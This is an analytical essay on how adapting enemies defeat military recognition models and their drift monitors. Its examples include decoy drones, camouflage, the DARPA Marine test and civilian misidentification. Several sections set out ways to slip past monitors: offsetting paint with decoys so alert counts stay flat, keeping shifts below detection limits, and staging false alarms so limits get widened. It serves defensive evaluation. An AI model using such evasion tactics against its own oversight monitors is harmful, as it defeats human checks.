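Russia has used reflectors on a large scale to make cheap drones resemble armed ones. Its main long-range attack drone is the Geran-2, a version of the Iranian Shahed-136 that costs $35,000 to $80,000, according to HuffPost's *Otra señal del rearme tecnológico ruso*. The Gerbera, a foam or plywood decoy, cost about $10,000 according to a 2024 Ukrainian estimate. War on the Rocks reports that the Gerbera and another decoy, the wooden Parodiya, both carry a Luneburg lens. This is a ball that focuses incoming radar waves on its far side, where a metal surface reflects them back towards the radar. A small ball can therefore return as strong an echo as a much larger object.

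Russia's plan to use decoy drones dates from late 2022, according to *Operation False Target*, a November 2024 investigation by the Associated Press. By the time of the investigation, one Russian factory was building about 40 unarmed drones a day and about 10 armed ones, and decoys made up more than half of the drones sent against Ukraine. Yurii Ihnat, a spokesman for the Ukrainian air force, said air defense crews see "just a point on the radar" with a speed, a direction and an altitude. The crews know that most of the points are probably harmless, but they have to jam or shoot at all of them because they can't tell which are armed.

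No public evidence shows how an automated classifier handles these drones. If the decoys fly like the armed drones, software that received only speed, direction and altitude could do no better than the crews. With 55% decoys, a calibrated model would give every point a 45% chance of being armed, and a commander defending a city would still fire at all of them. A classifier with more information, such as a camera image or the fine structure of the radar echo, might learn to tell them apart from examples of confirmed decoys.

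Even then, recognising a Gerbera would not show whether it was safe to ignore. By February 2026 Russia was using Gerberas as decoys, as explosive drones and to gather intelligence on air defences, and a wreck showed that one had carried a smaller attack drone, according to Adevărul's *O nouă provocare pentru apărarea antiaeriană ucraineană* (2026). Ukraine's military intelligence later described an enlarged version with a 25-kilogram warhead, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks*. *Built as a cheap Shahed lookalike, Russia’s Gerbera now flies* (Zoria, 2026) describes photographs of a Gerbera with a 10-kilogram warhead and a tank of incendiary mixture.

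In the second section's notation, p(armed|x) can rise while the image x stays the same. A model that had learned to label Gerberas "decoy, ignore" would then become dangerous even if it still recognised them just as well. This also limits what retraining can achieve, because a defender who learns to ignore one type of decoy gives the attacker a reason to arm some of them.

Other differences between the two kinds of drone may also be disappearing. HuffPost reports that Gerberas have begun to carry a 12-element antenna that resists jamming better. This is speculation, but if decoys used to lose their way under jamming more often than armed drones did, Ukrainian crews could have used that to tell them apart, and the new antenna would make this harder. Serhii Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian radio expert who published the pictures of the antenna, interprets them only as a sign that the antenna factory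 has raised its output.

### Changing behaviour instead of surfaces

Russia's newer drones also fly differently. Altman (2026) reports in *Russia's Jet-Powered Shahed Drones Are Quickly Evolving* that the Geran-4 uses speed and altitude to evade the low-cost interceptors that Ukraine depends on. In the Kyiv Independent's report, Ihnat said Russia launched more than 4,000 jet-powered drones and 4,740 propeller-driven ones in October 2026. Some jet models reach 600 kilometres per hour. A classifier that sorted targets by speed might confuse them with cruise missiles, but any effect on software would be a by-product of the reported aim of outrunning interceptors.

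Russian infantry have ridden motorcycles and civilian cars into attacks since at least 2024, apparently to cross open ground faster and to make up for lost armoured vehicles. Both reasons would apply even if human pilots flew every Ukrainian drone without software, so the change may not be a response to recognition models. Still, a model with classes only for tanks, trucks and armoured carriers has no suitable label for a soldier on a motorcycle. When vehicles disperse, a model also can't use the surrounding convoy to help identify a truck.

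Ukrainian units use false behaviour too. The War on the Rocks essay describes how its author's unit near Pokrovsk pretended to hold positions while it evacuated survivors elsewhere. It also describes an operation in September 2026 in which Ukraine's Third Army Corps jammed Russian drones, staged feints and created false signatures before retaking the settlement of Nove. The corps credits deception for much of the success. At most, these accounts show that deception fooled Russian soldiers and commanders, which is the second step of the evidence scale.

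The clearest published case of changed behaviour defeating a model comes from an American test. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing a system to detect people approaching a squad. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* quotes the account of the test in *Four Battlegrounds*, a 2023 book by the defence analyst Paul Scharre. Scharre's source was Phil Root, a deputy office director at DARPA.

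A squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of a DARPA robot's detection system to provide training data. On the seventh day, they tried to reach the robot and touch it without being detected. The robot stood in the middle of a roundabout, according to HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick*. The system detected none of the eight Marines who tried. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

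The box and the tree are coverings, like the nets and branches in the third section. The somersaults are different because the Marines' bodies remained in view and only their posture and movement changed. All of these tricks would probably have failed against a human guard. The Marines also had an advantage that few enemies have, because they had spent six days in front of the sensor and knew exactly what it had been shown.

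Eight attempts are too few to give a precise detection rate. Even if they had been independent, a system that detected 31% of such approaches would miss all eight about one time in twenty, and they weren't independent, since some Marines worked in pairs. Root, as quoted, doesn't name the model or give a detection rate for people who simply walked up that day. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the test did not indicate what AI could do in 2023, and detectors have improved since. The test reaches the third step of the evidence scale because the organisers knew both where the Marines were and what the system reported, but the public has only Root's recollection of it.

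### What a second sensor adds

Suppose an ordinary camera misses 30 of 100 trucks and a thermal camera misses 20. If their errors are independent and either camera can raise an alert, the pair misses only 6 trucks but raises more false alerts. If each camera wrongly flags 40 of 900 civilian vehicles, the operator has nearly 80 false alerts to reject instead of 40. Requiring both cameras to agree cuts the false alerts to about two, but then the pair finds only 56 of the trucks.

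A second sensor also makes disguises harder to make. A decoy that has to fool an ordinary camera, a thermal camera and a radar needs the right shape, heat and reflectors, all in the right places. Hiding a vehicle from one sensor can expose it to another, since surfaces that emit little heat are often metallic, and metal reflects radar well.

The benefit shrinks when one change defeats both sensors. If 25 of the 100 trucks wait in barns, neither camera can see them, and the pair misses about 30 trucks instead of 6. Thick foliage can have a similar effect, and dense fog weakens both kinds of camera but barely affects radar. Both models can also fail on unfamiliar behaviour if developers trained them on the same exercises, because neither the thermal nor the ordinary footage would include a somersaulting Marine.

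Civilian vehicles are the most difficult case. A civilian lorry loaded with shells has the same paint, engine heat and radar return as any other civilian lorry. Adding similar sensors won't help unless they pick up something about the cargo, the crew or the route.

### The risk to civilians

Suppose that 300 of the 900 civilian vehicles on the invented road from the earlier sections are plain lorries, and that the model flags none of them. The enemy then makes this switch, moving half of his 100 loads into lorries of the same kind. The side using the model can leave it as it is or retrain it to flag every such lorry.

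| Model | Military loads found | Civilian vehicles flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left as it is | 40 of 100 | 40 | 40% | 50% |
| Retrained to flag plain lorries | 90 of 100 | 340 | 90% | 21% |

Retraining greatly improves recall, but only 50 of the 350 plain lorries carry military loads, so six out of seven plain lorries the model flags are civilian. An operator who has a few seconds for each alert will approve strikes on some of these civilian lorries, and if a drone selected its own targets, no one would be there to reject the mistake. The arithmetic is similar if the model learns to flag motorcycles in an area where farmers also ride them.

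Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions permits ruses such as camouflage and decoys but forbids fighters to pretend to be civilians in order to kill, injure or capture an opponent. It also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt. A model's confidence score does not resolve that doubt if the model has never been tested against civilian vehicles carrying military loads.

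Civilians can be misidentified even if the enemy imitates nobody. When Shaya's networks had no training pictures of a vehicle from a particular angle, they labeled most such vehicles as another vehicle they had seen from that angle. His vehicles were all civilian, but a military's collection may consist largely of military ones, as MSTAR does. A classifier trained on such a collection, with no "unknown" output, would have to give a farm truck one of its mostly military labels.

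An enemy can also try to make a model mistake military equipment for civilian equipment. The U.S. Naval Institute article suggested that repainting a grey destroyer might be enough to fool a model that had learned to tell ships apart by colour. In *Investigating robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels*, Løkken, Aurdal and colleagues (2020) at Norway's defence research establishment digitally added computed patterns to photographs of frigates. One pattern clearly fooled the classifier used to design it into labelling the frigates civilian. Checkerboards and pieces of cruise ship pasted onto the same areas did not, which suggests that an odd surface alone wasn't enough.

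Those classifiers could answer only "military" or "civilian", so any frigate that stopped looking military was labeled civilian. This may be why the Norwegian patterns produced a harmless label when the boat patterns in the previous section did not. Each pattern was tested on only six pictures, and nobody painted a real ship. But a navy that believed such disguises worked would have reason to distrust a "civilian" result, and that distrust could endanger the crews of real cruise ships and freighters.

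## Why fixed alarm thresholds miss an adapting enemy

A side that fields a recognition model will want a warning when the model begins to fail. Ordinary software often stops with an error message when it receives the wrong kind of input, but *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) notes that machine-learning systems "tend to fail silently". A model shown a truck in unfamiliar paint still returns boxes and scores as usual. Developers therefore add a monitor, a second program that watches the model's inputs and outputs and raises an alarm when they look unusual. Here, "alarm" means a warning about the model, as distinct from an alert about a vehicle.

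### How the usual monitor works

The monitor compares the latest data, such as today's, with data from a period when the model was known to work, such as its first ten days in use. These two sets are called the current window and the reference window. The monitor reduces the comparison to a single number and raises an alarm if that number crosses a fixed limit, called a static threshold.

The simplest number to monitor is the daily count of alerts. Suppose it has averaged 400 with a standard deviation of 20, so a typical day is about 20 above or below the average. A common choice is to set the alarm limits three standard deviations either side of the average, here at 340 and 460. If the counts follow a bell curve, they will fall outside those limits about once a year even when nothing has changed.

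The monitor can also track the mean confidence score, or measure the distance between two whole distributions. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is a standard way to do the latter. It takes one number per alert, such as the confidence score, and works out what share of the scores lie at or below each value z, first in the reference window and then in the current one. The statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

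D = max over z of |F_ref(z) − F_cur(z)|

If 30% of the reference scores are 0.7 or lower, and 42% of today's are, then D is at least 0.12.

D is never quite zero, because two samples differ by chance even when nothing has changed. For large samples of n and m independent scores from the same distribution, chance alone pushes D above

c × √((n + m) ÷ nm)

with a probability that depends only on c. That probability is 5% for c = 1.36 and 0.1% for c = 1.95. With 4,000 reference scores and 400 from today, the two limits are 0.071 and 0.102. The first produces a false alarm every 20 days on average and the second every 1,000 days. Setting the limit therefore means deciding how many false alarms the staff will tolerate. Rabanser and colleagues used the 5% level in their experiments.

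The formula assumes that the scores are independent, but a truck that appears in 50 frames gives 50 similar scores, so false alarms would be more frequent than the formula predicts. A monitor can avoid this assumption by measuring how much the statistic varied in the past. DataEval, a software toolkit funded by the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, can split the reference data into chunks and set limits from the differences between them. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) proposes a similar method for AI agents that assist commanders, in which repeated runs establish a normal range and behaviour outside it counts as drift.

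Someone still has to choose the alarm threshold and decide what should happen when it is crossed. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) found no standard criteria in US acquisition guidance for detecting drift, which leaves programme offices unsure when declining performance requires them to step in.

### A road where the alert count hardly moves

In a larger invented example than the earlier one, 400 military trucks use a road each day. The model finds 90% of them and also flags 40 civilian vehicles, for a total of 400 alerts. The enemy then paints 100 of the trucks and sets out 50 decoys. The model finds only 40% of the painted trucks and flags 90% of the decoys.

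| | No change | Paint only | Decoys only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpainted trucks found | 360 of 400 | 270 of 300 | 360 of 400 | 270 of 300 |
| Painted trucks found | – | 40 of 100 | – | 40 of 100 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Decoys flagged | – | – | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| **Alerts** | **400** | **350** | **445** | **395** |
| Mean confidence | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
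| Recall | 90% | 77.5% | 90% | 77.5% |
| Precision | 90% | 88.6% | 80.9% | 78.5% |

The paint removed 50 alerts a day and the decoys added 45, so the daily alert count is 395, a quarter of a standard deviation below average. Yet the model now misses 90 trucks a day instead of 40, and its false alerts have risen from 40 to 85.

The mean confidence falls by less than 0.02, and ordinary changes in light and weather could easily cause a drop that large. This calculation assumes average scores of 0.80 for unpainted trucks and decoys, 0.65 for painted trucks that the model still finds, and 0.60 for civilian vehicles.

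The enemy doesn't have to plan this balance. He might paint trucks to protect them and set out decoys to use up drones, without thinking about a monitor. Either measure alone would still leave the expected count within the limits of 340 and 460.

### Missed trucks leave no record

A detector scores only what it detects, so the monitor has no data on the 60 of 100 painted trucks that the detector missed. The paint probably changed the appearance of the other 40 least, perhaps because they were dusty or in shade. The sample therefore leaves out the trucks that would best reveal the problem.

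The mean confidence score of the alerts can even rise as the model gets worse. Suppose the model raises an alert only for scores of at least 0.5, and a new camouflage net lowers every covered truck's score by 0.1. Trucks that used to score 0.55 now trigger no alert and drop out of the average. If there were many of them, the remaining alerts could have a higher mean score than before.

When the count does fall, the staff may conclude that trucks have left, rather than that the model is missing them. The model would also produce the 350 alerts in the "paint only" column, on average, if about 56 trucks had left and the rest were unpainted. A commander who believes the trucks have left may send the drones to another road, which would make the painted trucks even safer.

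The same ambiguity can hide a build-up. If the enemy increases his traffic from 400 trucks to 500 and paints 200 of them, the model finds 270 unpainted trucks and 80 painted ones. With the usual 40 false alerts, the total is 390 alerts. The enemy has moved 25% more trucks, but the alert count has fallen slightly. To tell these cases apart, the side using the model needs a truck count that doesn't depend on it, such as one from an independent audit.

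### Decoys look normal

Decoys, by contrast, do appear in the monitor's data but are unlikely to trigger an alarm. DataEval's *Distribution Shift* warns that monitoring a model's uncertainty will miss any change that "the model confidently misclassifies". It says catching these errors requires ground-truth labels, meaning someone has to establish what the objects really were.

Better software can't always detect enemy adaptation from images alone. Suppose the enemy replaces 50 trucks with 50 decoys that look identical to the drone's camera. The images now mean something different, but their distribution is the same, so any number a monitor calculates from them alone must also have the same distribution. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) makes this argument for monitors without labels in general. In its tests on non-military data, changing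 only the meaning moved none of the monitored measures.

Real decoys are rarely identical to trucks, so a sharp camera may reveal them. A sudden jump in alerts may also reveal them, since enemies don't usually withdraw exactly one truck for each decoy.

### Small groups disappear in the average

Vivid paint should be easier to notice than a good decoy, as long as enough of the data shows it. If a fraction δ of the current window comes from a new group and the rest is unchanged, then

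F_cur(z) − F_ref(z) = δ × (F_new(z) − F_ref(z))

The bracket can't exceed 1, so the true gap between the distributions can't exceed δ, however different the new group looks. On the invented road, 40 of the 395 alerts show painted trucks, so δ is about 0.10. Suppose the monitor tracks the share of white pixels in each box, and every painted truck has more white than any other vehicle. The gap then reaches its maximum of about 0.10, which exceeds the 5% limit of 0.071. The stricter limit of 0.102 is roughly level with the gap, so an alarm at that level would depend on chance.

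Operators usually don't know in advance which feature the enemy will change, so a monitor has to track many. A DataEval tutorial summarises each picture as 512 numbers. Testing all of them at the 5% level would produce about 26 false alarms a day if nothing had changed. The Bonferroni correction, which Rabanser and colleagues also used, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 512 tests, it raises the limit on D to about 0.12. The painted trucks' gap of 0.10 then falls below the limit, even though one of the features separates those trucks perfectly.

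Monitors that examine whole video frames dilute the change much further. If the drones record 50,000 frames a day and painted trucks appear in 500 of them, δ is 0.01. Averaging also dilutes the change. One of DataEval's detectors is designed to ignore shifts in the average of less than about 0.2 standard deviations. If 10% of the pictures show painted trucks, each of those pictures has to score about two standard deviations above normal to move the average that far, and if only 1% do, each has to score about 20 above.

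In experiments on simulated data, *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections* (2024) likewise found that commonly used detectors noticed a change in one subgroup only if that subgroup made up a large fraction of the data. The paper was concerned with minorities whom a model might begin to serve badly without anyone noticing, but an enemy's painted trucks are also a small subgroup of the data. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* also warns that a good overall success rate can hide severe local instability.

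*Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (2024) had more success by checking the model's performance in each subgroup, but this requires true labels, which missed trucks don't have. Another option is to score each picture for how unusual it looks, which avoids averaging. However, according to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), most such methods were designed for models that classify a whole image, and very few for models that find objects within one.

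### Slow change and the choice of reference

A fleet rarely changes overnight. Suppose the enemy paints two more trucks every day and sets out no decoys. Each painted truck lowers the expected number of alerts by 0.5, so the expected count falls by one a day. After 200 days the whole fleet is painted and recall has fallen to 40%.

Whether a monitor raises an alarm depends on its reference window. If it compares today's alert count with the previous ten days, the expected difference is only five or six alerts, far less than the 60 needed for an alarm. The difference never grows because the reference falls along with the count.

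A monitor that compares each day's count with the original average of 400 does better. The expected count takes 60 days to fall to the limit of 340, but ordinary variation would probably push one day's count below that limit after about a month, when recall is about 82%. The staff may still dismiss that first alarm as a quiet day.

A permanent reference becomes outdated as roads, seasons and front lines change, even if the enemy does not adapt. By winter, comparing new data with a reference from June may trigger an alarm every day. The natural response is to replace the reference with recent data, but if the enemy has already painted a third of his trucks, their low detection rate will be included in the new reference as normal.

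### Lowering the limit

Narrowing the limits would barely help. To notice the change from 400 alerts to 395, the monitor would need limits of about 395 and 405. It would then raise an alarm on 80% of days when nothing had changed and on 81% of days with the paint and decoys, so an alarm would be almost no evidence that the enemy had adapted.

Intermediate limits still create a lot of work. Suppose the fielding side runs 200 of these monitors, covering 50 stretches of road with four statistics each:

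| Limit, in standard deviations | False alarms per monitor | False alarms per day, all monitors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 a year | 0.5 |
| 2 | 17 a year | 9 |
| 1 | 116 a year | 63 |

If each alarm takes an analyst two hours to investigate, limits set at two standard deviations will occupy more than two analysts full time, and limits set at one standard deviation will occupy about 16. Analysts who keep finding nothing will soon stop looking closely.

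More data doesn't solve the problem either. With 100,000 scores in each window, the 5% limit on D falls to 0.006, and a slightly cloudier day would push D past it. According to DataEval, very large batches make trivial differences statistically significant, and someone still has to judge whether a difference matters. Rabanser and colleagues note that data shift constantly in practice, often harmlessly, and that measuring the harm directly requires labels.

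The enemy can also set off alarms on purpose. If he puts out 80 decoys for one day, the model flags about 72 of them and the count rises to 472. He takes them away before anyone investigates. After several such days, the staff might widen the limits to 300 and 500. He could then paint almost 200 trucks, without using decoys, and the expected count would stay within the new limits even though recall would be about 65%.

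*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) describes a related danger for models that update themselves when their data change. An opponent can inject examples that seem to come from new conditions, and these can slow the update, exaggerate it or steer it in the wrong direction. Hasty retraining after a false alarm could have a similar effect.

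### What theory proves about a hidden change

*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) points out that an attacker may study the drift detector and then hide from it. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledged this risk. Their method compresses images into a few numbers before comparing them, so many different images end up with the same numbers. They thought this was very unlikely to hide a harmful change by accident, but said the method was not a defence against worst-case attacks.

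*Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) identifies exactly which changes a detector that compares two windows of data will always miss. The theorem assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't cover errors caused by small samples. Whether a change is always missed depends on which windows the detector compares, not on the statistic it uses. If the change averages out over every pair of windows, even a perfect distance measure finds no difference. Similarly, a daily alert count can't show that trucks have moved from day to night if the total stays the same.

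Tests of the theorem used artificial streams of 1,000 data points, with 500 runs for each set-up. All the streams contained real changes. Where the theorem predicted that a detector would miss the change, the detector's lowest p-value was mostly between 0.2 and 0.65, far above the usual cutoff of 0.05. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if nothing had changed. In nearly all the other cases, the p-value was close to zero.

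Defenders may catch a change that one detector misses by running several with different reference windows. Lengthening the window from 100 points to 150 exposed some changes that the shorter window had missed. Hinder and colleagues add that such hidden changes may be numerically unstable. An enemy moving real trucks could hardly time his movements as precisely as they timed the changes in their data.

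*Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2025) examines how long an opponent can hide a change by making it small. It analyses the CuSum procedure, which adds up the evidence for a change over time, never letting the total fall below zero, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. If the size of the change is known in advance, no other detector with the same false-alarm rate has a shorter worst-case average delay, so a delay that CuSum can't avoid is a minimum for the others too.

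Let γ be the average time between false alarms and μ the size of the shift, in standard deviations of the daily figure. The delay and γ are linked through the alarm limit h:

γ = (2/μ²)(eʰ − h − 1)

average delay = (2/μ²)(e⁻ʰ + h − 1)

If the staff accept one false alarm every γ days on average, the alarm takes about 6 days to detect an ordinary shift of one standard deviation when γ is 100, 10 days when γ is 1,000, and 15 days when γ is 10,000. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore adds only 4 or 5 days of delay. But an opponent who knows γ can shrink the shift to 1/√γ standard deviations, which raises the delays to about 56, 560 and 5,600 days. The delay is then always about 56% of γ, so the staff wait more than half as long for a true alarm as they would expect to wait for a false one.

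Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026) proved a similar result in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* for data that arrive one observation at a time, as daily counts do. The result covers changes in the spread of the data as well as the average. They name military operations among the fields where even a short delay can matter.

A small shift also helps the enemy less. Ramtin and colleagues define the damage as the size of the shift multiplied by the delay. The next table applies their continuous-time formulas to the invented road, where one standard deviation is 20 alerts, with one false alarm every 1,000 days. It assumes the enemy uses only paint.

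| Alerts prevented per day | Average days until the alarm | Alerts prevented by then |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 110 |
| 20 | 10 | 210 |
| 10 | 31 | 310 |
| 2 | 243 | 490 |
| 0.2 | 818 | 160 |

The enemy's most damaging choice is to prevent about two alerts a day, which is hardly worth the effort for an army moving 400 trucks. Even a simple monitor can therefore usefully limit what an enemy hides by stealth.

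This reassurance depends on two conditions that may not hold in war. First, the damage must stop when the alarm sounds. If the fielding side needs a month to collect pictures and retrain the model, an enemy who prevents 50 alerts a day prevents 1,500 in that time, so he gains little by waiting for months to avoid detection. Second, the damage must be proportional to the shift the monitor measures. When the enemy uses paint and decoys together, the model misses 50 more trucks but the count falls by only 5 alerts. Even CuSum would take about 83 days on average to detect a shift that small.

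The theory also assumes that the opponent knows more than a real one probably would. In the theory, he knows the false-alarm rate and can set the shift exactly, but the staff of a Russian truck depot probably don't know which statistics Ukraine monitors or what limits it uses. An attacker can also misjudge a detector. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) found that larger alterations to malicious software sometimes made the software easier for a drift detector to catch.

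### The case for fixed limits

Static thresholds remain useful because they are easy to run and audit. Counting alerts and comparing the total with two limits requires no labels and hardly any computing power. An investigator can look up the limit, the day's count and the date of the alarm, then check whether the staff responded. This is much harder with a monitor that keeps adjusting itself. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* cites research in which adaptive monitors of AI agents detected problems faster than static thresholds did, but an adaptive baseline can also come to treat the enemy's new paint as normal.

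Fixed limits work well when a change is large and affects most of the data. DataEval's *Monitor shifts in operational data* demonstrates this by adding random noise to the last 60% of about 5,800 everyday photographs. It splits the photographs into five consecutive chunks and compares each with a clean reference set. On one distance measure, which has an upper limit of 1.8, the two clean chunks score 1.3 and 0.2, and the three noisy ones score between 20 and 23. Three other detectors also flag all three noisy chunks and only those. This is an easy test because the noise affects every picture in those chunks at once, but real failures can be just as easy to detect. The Air Force program that switched to an overhead sensor received a completely different kind of image, and a basic comparison with its training pictures would very likely have shown this.

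Painting most of a fleet in vivid colours is another crude change. If the enemy painted 300 of the 400 trucks, the expected count would fall to 250, far below the limit of 340. Nearly half of the remaining alerts would show painted trucks, so a colour test would find a gap of up to 0.48. To bring the count back to 340, the enemy would need 100 decoys as convincing as the first 50, and the colour test would still raise an alarm.

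## Monitoring that can reveal enemy adaptation

To measure recall, the side using the model needs a set of trucks that it found without the model's help. Collecting this set takes staff time, but it can be small. In the previous section's invented road example, the enemy paints 100 of its 400 trucks and sets out 50 decoys, and recall falls from 90% to 77.5% while the daily alert count barely changes. About 50 independently found trucks are usually enough to reveal the fall. If reviewers look only at painted trucks, six are enough.

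### Finding trucks without the model

Checking the alerts can't show how many targets the model missed. Analysts who check all 395 of the day's alerts will find 310 real trucks, whether the model missed 90 others or 900.

There are at least four ways to find trucks that don't depend on the model:

- Another sensor can watch the same road. A thermal camera suits a check on painted trucks, since paint probably does little to hide their heat.
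- People can search a random sample of the frames that the model did not flag.
- Intelligence can supply a count, for instance from an intercepted convoy schedule or an observer at a bridge.
- Inspectors can examine vehicles on the ground once their own side controls the area.

Human review is probably the easiest to start, because the footage already exists. Suppose the drones record 50,000 frames a day, each truck appears in five of them, and the model flags either all five or none. That leaves about 48,000 unflagged frames. Reviewers pick 1,000 of these at random and find a truck in nine. Scaling that rate to all 48,000 frames and dividing by five gives about 86 missed trucks. If the model correctly flagged 310 trucks, its estimated recall is 310 ÷ (310 + 86), or 78%. At ten seconds a frame, the review takes less than three hours. Because it found only nine frames with trucks, the 95%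 confidence interval for recall is wide, from about 65% to 89%. Several days of review would narrow it.

The second route can estimate recall without finding every truck. The estimate is the share of the trucks it finds that the model also found, provided those trucks are typical. Suppose 30 of 100 trucks are under nets. The model finds 63 of the 70 uncovered trucks and 6 of the 30 netted ones, so its true recall is 69%. Reviewers find all the uncovered trucks but only 15 of the netted ones, 3 of which the model also found. They would estimate recall at 66 of 85 trucks, or 78%. The audit overestimates recall whenever a disguise works on both the model and the reviewers.

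Matching an independent report to an alert can also go wrong. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance*, from December 2026, describes a dummy launcher that Ukraine's 42nd Brigade found at a Russian position. The brigade believes that Russian troops put such dummies near real weapons so that drone crews searching for the source of artillery fire find the dummy first. Its spokesman also described a wrecked tank disguised to look as if it had just fired, while the working tank was better hidden in a shelter nearby.

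Suppose a model flags a wreck but misses a working tank nearby. An auditor who has only a report that a tank fired from the area might match that report to the alert on the wreck. The audit would then record one correct detection instead of one false alert and one miss. Reports without a precise location should therefore go into a separate "uncertain" category.

### Destroyed decoys in strike footage

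An attacker who relies on strike footage can mistakenly count a decoy as a real kill. In January 2026, a Russian drone hit what looked like an F-16 fighter at Kanatovo airfield in central Ukraine. Russian outlets announced a successful strike on a fighter, according to Charter 97's *ВСУ обманули россиян, заманив в ловушку с помощью F-16* (2026). But the aircraft had a rectangular air intake, which a real F-16 doesn't have, and Ukraine's air force had not used the airfield since July 2022. Večernji list's *Neugodno iznenađenje* (2026) adds that the aircraft's wings drooped.

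The drone unit may not have mistaken its target for a real F-16. Mondo's *Pojavio se snimak na kom ruski dron uništava ukrajinski avion* (2026) reports that the unit's own post called the target a mock-up for training technicians, though the post doesn't show what the operator believed before the strike. A list of losses compiled from the news reports would still have included an F-16.

On the invented road, suppose operators reject the 40 civilian vehicles and drones destroy everything else that the model flagged. The log counts 355 kills, although 45 of them were decoys. It contains no missed trucks, because drones attacked only vehicles that the model had flagged. Judged by this log, the model would have perfect precision and perfect recall. If developers used the footage for training, they would label the 45 decoys "truck".

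NATO tried to correct for this kind of error after the 1999 war in Kosovo. Its analysts accepted a pilot's claim only if a second source supported it, such as cockpit video, later imagery or a statement from a forward air controller. About half of the mission reports failed this test, according to *True Blue* (2000), an Air & Space Forces Magazine article by a US Air Force consultant. The Independent reported that NATO's count of tanks hit fell from 110 to 93, and its count of troop carriers hit from 210 to 153. The counts fell partly because pilots had hit decoys or struck the same target more than once, according to CBS News (1999).

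But even this careful assessment started from the hits pilots reported, so it could identify decoys and duplicate reports but not tanks that pilots had flown over without noticing.

Inspectors began work on the ground only in early July, after Serbian forces had taken equipment home on about a hundred heavy transporters. In *Attacking Fielded Forces*, Haun (2019) describes returning in 2010 to six places he had bombed as an A-10 pilot. Witnesses supported his reports where he had seen the target himself, but not his report on a long metal barn, which he had attacked partly because heavy vehicle tracks led to it. The sample is small, and unexploded bombs kept him away from the areas where the Serbs had put many of their decoys.

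A reviewer who infers a truck from tracks and a barn is relying on context, as recognition models often do. The audit should record whether the reviewer saw the vehicle or only inferred it.

### Splitting the results

If the model's recall has fallen only on painted trucks, an average over all trucks hides the drop. Auditors should therefore record each truck's type, location and surface, along with the time of day, and calculate recall separately for each group. They should record these details before they learn whether the model found the truck, because otherwise they may look harder for unusual paint on the trucks it missed.

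A difference between groups doesn't prove that the surface caused it. In 1918 the British Admiralty compared ships in dazzle paint with ordinary ones, and Fast Company's *Russia is using a World War I camouflage design* (2026) gives the results:

| | Dazzle paint | No dazzle paint |
|---|---|---|
| Sailings on which the ship was attacked | 1.47% | 1.12% |
| Torpedoed ships that sank | 43% | 54% |

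Paint looks harmful in the first row and helpful in the second. If the navy painted the ships on its most dangerous routes first, that could explain the first row even if paint had no effect. Fast Company finds a clearer sign in American figures, which show that 78 merchant ships without camouflage and only 18 with it were sunk between March and November 1918. But these counts mean little without the number of ships of each kind at sea.

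Painted trucks may use the most dangerous roads or drive mostly at night, so the fairest comparison is between painted and unpainted trucks on the same road, in the same hour and at a similar distance from the drone.

### How many trucks an audit needs

The required sample depends on how far recall has fallen and how often the auditors can accept a wrong answer. A common choice is a one-sided 5% test with 80% power. If recall is still 90%, the test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time, and if recall has fallen to the level in question, it notices 80% of the time. With p₀ as the old recall and p₁ as the new, the usual approximation is

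n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₀ − p₁)]²

For a fall from 0.9 to 0.775, the top of the fraction is 0.845 and the bottom is 0.125, so n is about 46. This is slightly too low because the formula uses a smooth bell curve to approximate a count of whole trucks. An exact binomial calculation gives 54 trucks, with an alarm if the model missed ten or more.

| What the auditors test | Trucks needed | Alarm if the model missed |
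|---|---|---|
| All trucks: 90% to 77.5%, exact | 54 | 10 or more |
| Painted trucks: 90% to 40%, exact | 6 | 3 or more |
| Painted trucks as one of 20 groups | 10 | 5 or more |

The painted group needs only six trucks because its recall fell by 50 points. When a quarter of the fleet is painted, auditors need to find about 24 trucks at random to get six painted ones, roughly half as many as they would need to detect the drop in overall recall. The difference is larger when fewer trucks are painted. If only 20 of the 400 trucks were painted, overall recall would fall to 87.5%, and by the formula auditors would need about 950 trucks to detect the drop. They would need only about 120 to get six painted ones.

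Auditors rarely know which group to test, so the last row of the table includes the Bonferroni correction from the previous section for 20 groups. This raises the requirement to ten painted trucks, which is still modest.

All these figures hold only if the observations are independent. Ten trucks in a single convoy, seen from the same angle under the same cloud, count as fewer than ten independent observations.

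### Testing after every truck

Auditors who wait for a full batch of 54 trucks may learn about a problem late. A cumulative test avoids this wait by updating after every case. Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, describe the same delay in surgical monitoring, where charts that group operations by month or quarter show results only at the end of each period.

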